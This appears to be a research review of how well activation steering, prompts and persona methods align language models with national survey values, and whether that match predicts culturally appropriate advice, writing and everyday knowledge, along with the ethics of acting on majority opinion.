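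An old survey can still be more current than a model's default answers. When the prompt named a country but no year, the models' answers best matched a survey older than the latest one, by an average of 4.5 years for Gemini and 7.0 years for Claude Opus 4.8. Steering such a model toward the latest survey would update its answers, though not to the present day.

### From matching answers to representing values

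In that study, naming a country in the prompt, with no other detail, brought the four models close to its survey results, cutting their average distance by 61% to 71%. If this accuracy came from detailed knowledge of each society, the models should also roughly reproduce how the society had changed, so Daryani and colleagues tested earlier survey years as well.

The models did much worse. In ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, they typically reproduced between 45% and 68% of the distance. Six other countries had reversed direction. In only four of the 24 combinations of model and country did the model make a sharp turn at the right time and cover at least half of the real movement. All four models also showed movement in countries that had hardly changed. Daryani and colleagues caution that the models may contain historical knowledge that simply mentioning the year does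 not bring out. Still, a model could match today's averages after learning little more than that Japan is secular and Jordan is religious.

When a model steered with a detailed country prompt matches a survey, a simpler explanation is that it repeats what the prompt tells it. Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, tested how readily models do this. For their benchmark, CultureLens, a language model wrote 9,261 everyday situations set in 75 countries, using an online guide to national customs. In one, the model being tested has to advise a host in Indonesia whose guest has brought a wrapped present. According to the guide, Indonesians don't open gifts right away. The researchers gave three models the country alone, the country with the true norm, or the country with a false norm stating the opposite. Two other language models then judged whether the advice fitted the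 documented norm.

| Information in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 58.2% | 63.2% | 74.5% |
| Country and true norm | 92.6% | 93.1% | 95.5% |
| Country and false norm | 17.6% | 16.2% | 42.9% |

The models retained the correct information after reading the false norm. In situations that Llama handled correctly when given only the country's name, it gave the right advice 25.5% of the time after reading the false norm. When the researchers blocked the model from attending to the norm while it answered, the figure rose to 88.9%. Gemma's rose from 17.6% to 85.7%. Accuracy for all three models fell to between 5.0% and 7.5% when the false norm was attributed to a guide to local customs, and rose to between 43.2% and 91.0% when the user expressed doubt.

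A survey profile in the prompt can therefore hide a model's existing knowledge as well as add to it. For example, a model given the mistaken description of Minh from Vietnam as "Not very happy" would probably answer to match that description, even if it could have answered more accurately from the country's name alone.

There is some evidence that models represent differences between countries even when the prompts aren't survey questions. Arif and colleagues used prompts about gifts and feedback to measure how far apart each model's internal representations of 43 countries are. These distances correlated with the countries' distances in the World Values Survey at 0.34 for Llama, 0.28 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen. Repeating survey answers can't explain these correlations. But neighboring countries often share languages and food as well as values, so the models could produce correlations of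 this size without representing values.

Other researchers use a sparse autoencoder to look for culture inside a model. This is a network that rewrites the model's activations as a combination of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Many features have a recognizable meaning. In *Deciphering Cultural Representations in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Zou, Jiao and Hu (2026) removed ten culture-related features at one layer of Gemma 2 9B. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about culture fell from 0.57 to 0.31, while removing random features hardly changed it. The same features tended to recur when the researchers reworded a question, which they take as evidence of abstract cultural knowledge.

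But the example rewordings still name the country. A feature that detects "China" in any sentence would pass the rewording test, and removing it would make the model less able to identify which country the question is about. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (Khanuja, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem by removing the country names from statements about 22 countries and training a simple classifier to identify the country from the model's activations. The classifier scored 53.2, compared with 4.5 for guessing, so the models connect customs to countries even when the country isn't named. But the features the paper describes concern things like olive oil, tea, cuisine and institutions. They don't show that the model has learned how much people in Greece trust each other.

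A model that represented a set of values should also choose actions that fit them. *Exploring the value-action gap*, a bachelor's thesis (Lakerveld, 2026), gave models personas built from the cultural map's variables, without steering. For each dilemma, the models said how far they agreed with a value and, separately, which of six actions they would take. The gap between the two can range from 0 to 2. For Qwen3.6 27B, it averaged 0.642 without a persona, 0.379 with moderate personas, and 0.563 with mixed personas, which combined views such as belief in God and support for abortion. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, the gap was larger with mixed personas than with no persona. The small gap for moderate personas is partly an artifact, because two middling answers are always close together. The result for mixed personas is more worrying, since many real people hold such combinations of views.

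### From values to good conduct

Suppose a steered model exactly matches India's average on the importance of God, and a user in Lucknow asks it to plan a parent's funeral and the meal afterward. A Hindu family will usually want a cremation and may want vegetarian food. A Muslim family will want a burial, normally as soon as possible, and halal food. Both families may rate the importance of God at 10, because the survey item measures how much religion matters to people, not what their religion requires. A model that matches the average could therefore still suggest burial to the Hindu family or put pork on the Muslim family's menu.

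An unsteered model could score badly on the survey because it answers the question like a secular European. It could still plan a good funeral if it prompts the user for the family's community and has accurate information about each community's customs.

Values matter where custom leaves room for choice. The family might wonder whether to wait two days so that a son can fly home from Canada. A strongly secular model could consider only flight times, and steering might make it give more weight to the religious objection to a delay. Even then, the model can ask what the family wants, which is a better guide than India's average.

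CultureLens allows a more systematic test, because 3,495 of its situations come with a statement of a relevant value. In one from Thailand, a colleague has presented a plan full of errors. The value is that avoiding offense to others is important, and the norm is that people generally avoid direct criticism. Here is how often the models' written advice fitted the norm in these situations:

| Information in the prompt | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
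|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 62.9% | 69.4% | 77.4% |
| Value | 64.3% | 60.8% | 75.1% |
| Country and value | 75.9% | 77.8% | 88.8% |
| Country, value and norm | 93.2% | 91.8% | 98.1% |

Stating the value in the prompt helped when the prompt also named the country, which gives some support to inferring conduct from values. Stating the value alone worked no better overall than naming the country alone. Even with both, between 11% and 24% of the advice did not match the norm, and most of these mismatches disappeared when the prompt included a description of what people actually do.

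The models scored higher when they chose between two options than when they wrote open-ended answers. Given only the value, Llama picked the right option 81.6% of the time, Gemma 94.1% and Qwen 93.4%. Arif and colleagues conclude that multiple-choice scores overstate how well a model behaves in open-ended answers. Lucky guesses explain part of the difference. A model that can identify the right option in about 63% of cases and picks at random in the rest would score 81.6%, so guessing can account for Llama's higher multiple-choice score. The same correction gives about 88% for Gemma and 87% for Qwen, still well above their open-ended scores of 60.8% and 75.1%. When the prompt gives only the country, the correction removes nearly the whole difference for all three models. The clearest gap is therefore between recognizing which option fits a value and working out what the value requires without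 being given options. Dang and colleagues' two-option dilemmas would not reveal this gap.

### Steered models on writing and everyday knowledge

Several groups have tested activation steering directly on cultural tasks. Khanuja and colleagues built a vector for each country from features that were more active in statements about that country than in statements about the other 21. Steered models answered creative writing prompts, and two language models judged which texts better reflected the country. For Gemma 2 9B, steering without naming the country won 48% of comparisons against a prompt with "I am from" followed by the country's name, and lost 24%. It also produced rarer cultural references. The prompt and vector together won 55% of comparisons against the prompt alone.

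Results varied widely between countries. Steering toward Thailand won 19 of 25 comparisons and lost three. Steering toward Egypt won five and lost 11, but won 13 and lost five when the prompt also named Egypt. The comparison probably overstates steering's advantage somewhat. For each country, the researchers chose the smallest strength at which the steered texts scored higher than the prompted ones, so some of the wins may result from that choice. The competing prompt was also weak, since the same wording barely moved GPT-5.4's survey answers toward the user's country. And a judge looking for signs of Thailand may favor a text crammed with them.

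*YaPO* (Bounhar, Elbadry and colleagues, 2026) compares four kinds of steering vector on Gemma 2 2B, a small model, using multiple-choice and open-ended questions about 15 cultures. Google's Gemini wrote the reference answers, which the researchers then filtered, so a high score partly reflects agreement with Gemini. A language model scored the open-ended answers out of ten. The table gives averages for three Portuguese-speaking countries and four Arabic-speaking countries or regions, for prompts that name the country.

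| Method | Portuguese, multiple choice | Portuguese, written | Arabic, multiple choice | Arabic, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 26.2% | 5.79 | 21.7% | 3.07 |
| Average difference | 42.8% | 2.64 | 21.7% | 2.07 |
| Average difference in features | 39.0% | 5.82 | 21.1% | 2.92 |
| Trained vector | 31.2% | 6.15 | 23.9% | 3.21 |
| Trained vector of features (YaPO) | 44.0% | 5.92 | 24.7% | 3.21 |

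The average-difference method, which Dang and colleagues also use, raised multiple-choice accuracy in Portuguese by 16.6 points but cut the written score by more than half. On the multiple-choice results alone, it would have looked successful. Bounhar and colleagues think that one coarse direction suppresses the variety and detail that longer texts need. The steering strength may also have been wrong for writing, since the method worked only within a narrow range of strengths even on multiple choice. Their own method, YaPO, improved both scores in both languages, though the written scores rose by less than 0.2 points. They also seem to have trained separate vectors for the two formats, in which case their results don't show that one vector can improve both scores.

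Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7*, used steering vectors for languages instead of countries. They built each vector by averaging a model's activations over sentences in one language and subtracting the average for other languages. The SemEval competition's questions cover everyday life, such as which sport men in Ireland most like to watch. Their 72-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 86.96% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, which placed the team seventh of 17.

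Almost all of that score came from the model and its prompt. In later tests, steering added at most 1.5 percentage points for any one place and lowered the score for others, and the average change in any setup was below half a point. Random vectors had even less effect, so the language vectors did something specific, but it was not reliably useful. Improvements on multiple-choice questions did not predict improvements on short written answers. With the prompt that named the region, steering worked best at layer 2 for multiple-choice questions and layer 8 for written answers. Ecuador and Mexico also share one Spanish vector, which can't express any difference between them.

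### Survey match and task performance on the same model

None of these steering studies compares a model's survey match with its score on norms, everyday knowledge or writing. Dang and colleagues measured map position and Global-MMLU on the same steered models, but Global-MMLU mostly tests academic knowledge. Zou and colleagues came close by testing two steered models on a mixture of World Values Survey questions, Pew questions, a test of social norms and a test of everyday knowledge. But their main results give one accuracy per culture for the whole mixture, so a gain on survey questions could hide a loss on norms.

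The size of their gain is also uncertain. For Llama 3.1 8B, they report average accuracies of 0.63 with a cultural prompt and 0.66 with steering, but averaging the eight cultures listed in the same table gives 0.646 and 0.650, which is almost no difference. For Gemma 2 9B, steering still leads by about 0.02.

The best available comparison comes from DISCA, a method that adjusts the scores of answer options instead of activations. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* reports results for DISCA and simpler uses of its personas on both Pew questions and NormAd. NormAd asks whether behavior in a described situation is socially acceptable in a given country, and the possible answers are "yes", "no" and "neutral". For Pew, lower distances are better.

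| Method | Pew distance, Qwen2.5-7B | NormAd accuracy, 7B | Pew distance, Qwen2.5-14B | NormAd accuracy, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.613 | 55.4% | 0.669 | 53.0% |
| Survey-profile prompt | 0.593 | 57.4% | 0.613 | 54.7% |
| Average of the four personas | 0.569 | 57.6% | 0.588 | 55.0% |
| Majority vote of the personas | 0.634 | 57.4% | 0.632 | 54.6% |
| DISCA | 0.584 | 57.6% | 0.611 | 55.4% |

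Most methods improved both the match with Pew results and accuracy on NormAd, which is some evidence that information from a values survey helps with norms. But the size of one improvement is a poor predictor of the other. On the smaller model, the majority vote moved the answers further from the Pew results and still raised NormAd accuracy by about two points. This makes sense because a vote concentrates the answers, which hurts a comparison of distributions but not a test with one correct answer. The NormAd gains are also small, since two points on 622 questions is about a dozen answers.

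The survey personas helped only when the prompt lacked better information. When the prompt stated the relevant rule of thumb, the smaller model scored 74.8% on its own and 70.8% with DISCA. In a writing test, selecting texts with DISCA increased references to the target country from 8 to 47 when the prompt didn't name the country. When the prompt named the country, references fell from 245 to 189.

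DISCA's survey match did not even carry over to other surveys. On MENAValues, which uses opinion polls from 14 countries in the Middle East and North Africa, its distance from the human answers was 0.662, compared with 0.660 for no intervention and 0.642 for a prompt that only named the country. The researchers point out that half of the countries had no World Values Survey data and received a regional profile instead, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the average distance also rose slightly in the other seven. On CDEval, a set of dilemmas based on Hofstede's cultural dimensions, DISCA's ranking of countries correlated with Hofstede's scores at 0.127, compared with 0.268 for naming the country.

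Training on survey answers has also had mixed effects. Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *From Surveys to Narratives* that training on World Values Survey data alone can make a model represent different cultures more uniformly and interfere with its factual knowledge. Adding material from Wikipedia and NormAd made the representations more distinct, although the effect on practical tasks varied.

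A small experiment could fill the gap for activation steering. Researchers could steer one model toward ten countries at several strengths, measure how far its answers to unused survey questions are from each country's, and score its written advice on CultureLens. If advice improved most in the countries and at the strengths where the survey match improved most, a survey score would be a useful stand-in for conduct. The results from *YaPO* and SemEval suggest that the best settings for survey match and for advice would differ.

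### Describing a majority and deciding by it

Suppose 60% of people in a country say that homosexuality is never justifiable. A model that reports this figure accurately is useful to a journalist, and also to a gay teenager who wants to know what to expect from the neighbors. Steering instead makes the model itself lean toward the majority's answer, and it may still lean that way when the teenager asks for advice. Homosexuality is one of the ten survey items used to build the map, so steering a model toward a country on the map can easily change how it treats this question.

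How closely a model agrees with a population doesn't determine whether it should act on that population's views. The DISCA researchers say this about their own scores, and add that deciding whether it should requires ethical review and the involvement of the people affected. The two questions are easy to confuse because papers use the word "alignment" for both.

Supporters of steering can reasonably reply that an unsteered model isn't neutral, since it applies a mostly American set of values to everyone, and nobody in Vietnam or Egypt chose those either. This supports giving users a choice, but it doesn't favor a national average over the alternatives. Someone in Cairo may want a model that reflects Egyptian majority opinion, one that reflects the views of Egypt's Christians, or one that doesn't offer opinions. The DISCA paper recommends using people's own stated preferences where available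 and never inferring values from nationality. A system that sets the steering strength from a user's location would violate the second recommendation.

Such a system could harm minorities the most, and the survey samples too few of them to describe them well. India's latest sample has 1,692 respondents, so a community that makes up 2% of the population would contribute about 34. To limit the harm, DISCA penalizes changes that go against any of its four personas, but by its own internal measure at least one persona still lost out in just over half of the crash dilemmas. The personas are synthetic and differ mainly in age, so this figure doesn't measure how often real groups would be harmed. A steering vector with one strength per country lacks even this protection.

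Stereotyping is a related risk. Khanuja and colleagues warn that steering too strongly could produce caricatures. Models can also make a false generalization sound convincing. In the CultureLens results, the three models presented their advice as the custom of the named country in 93% to 98% of answers after reading a false norm. Arif and colleagues largely prevented this by training the models on examples that correct false norms, which raised the share of suitable advice to between 85% and 93%. But they point out that a model trained this way may also dismiss a person who describes a real custom of their own community. A user's account of their own family should normally count for more than anything the model has learned about the country.

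### What survey comparisons do well

Surveys are a good way to find out whose views a model reflects by default. They contain answers from real people in dozens of countries, and a test costs little to run. Most tests of norms or writing instead rely on guidebooks or on other language models as judges.

The lean toward the United States found in survey comparisons also appears in tests without survey questions. When Khanuja and colleagues gave Gemma 2 9B writing prompts that named no country, 33.1% of the texts were closest to its internal representation of the United States and 26.9% to that of the United Kingdom. In CultureLens, when no country was named, the models' advice fitted the norms of five English-speaking countries 22 to 26 percentage points more often than those of the other countries. Naming the country reduced the gap to between 7 and 9 points. Survey comparisons are therefore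 a reasonable guide to how unsteered models will behave on other tasks. The same can't be assumed for steered models, because researchers may have chosen the steering strength to improve the survey score.

Survey matching is also the right test when the goal is to simulate public opinion. Someone who wants to try out a questionnaire before paying for interviews needs realistic answers, not a model that can also help with practical tasks such as planning a funeral. The match should hold on new questions, and for the groups of interest as well as the whole country. It also has to be recent enough for the topic. Even strong models understate how much countries have changed, so a researcher who wants to know how Brazilian opinion has moved since 2018 still has to survey Brazilians.
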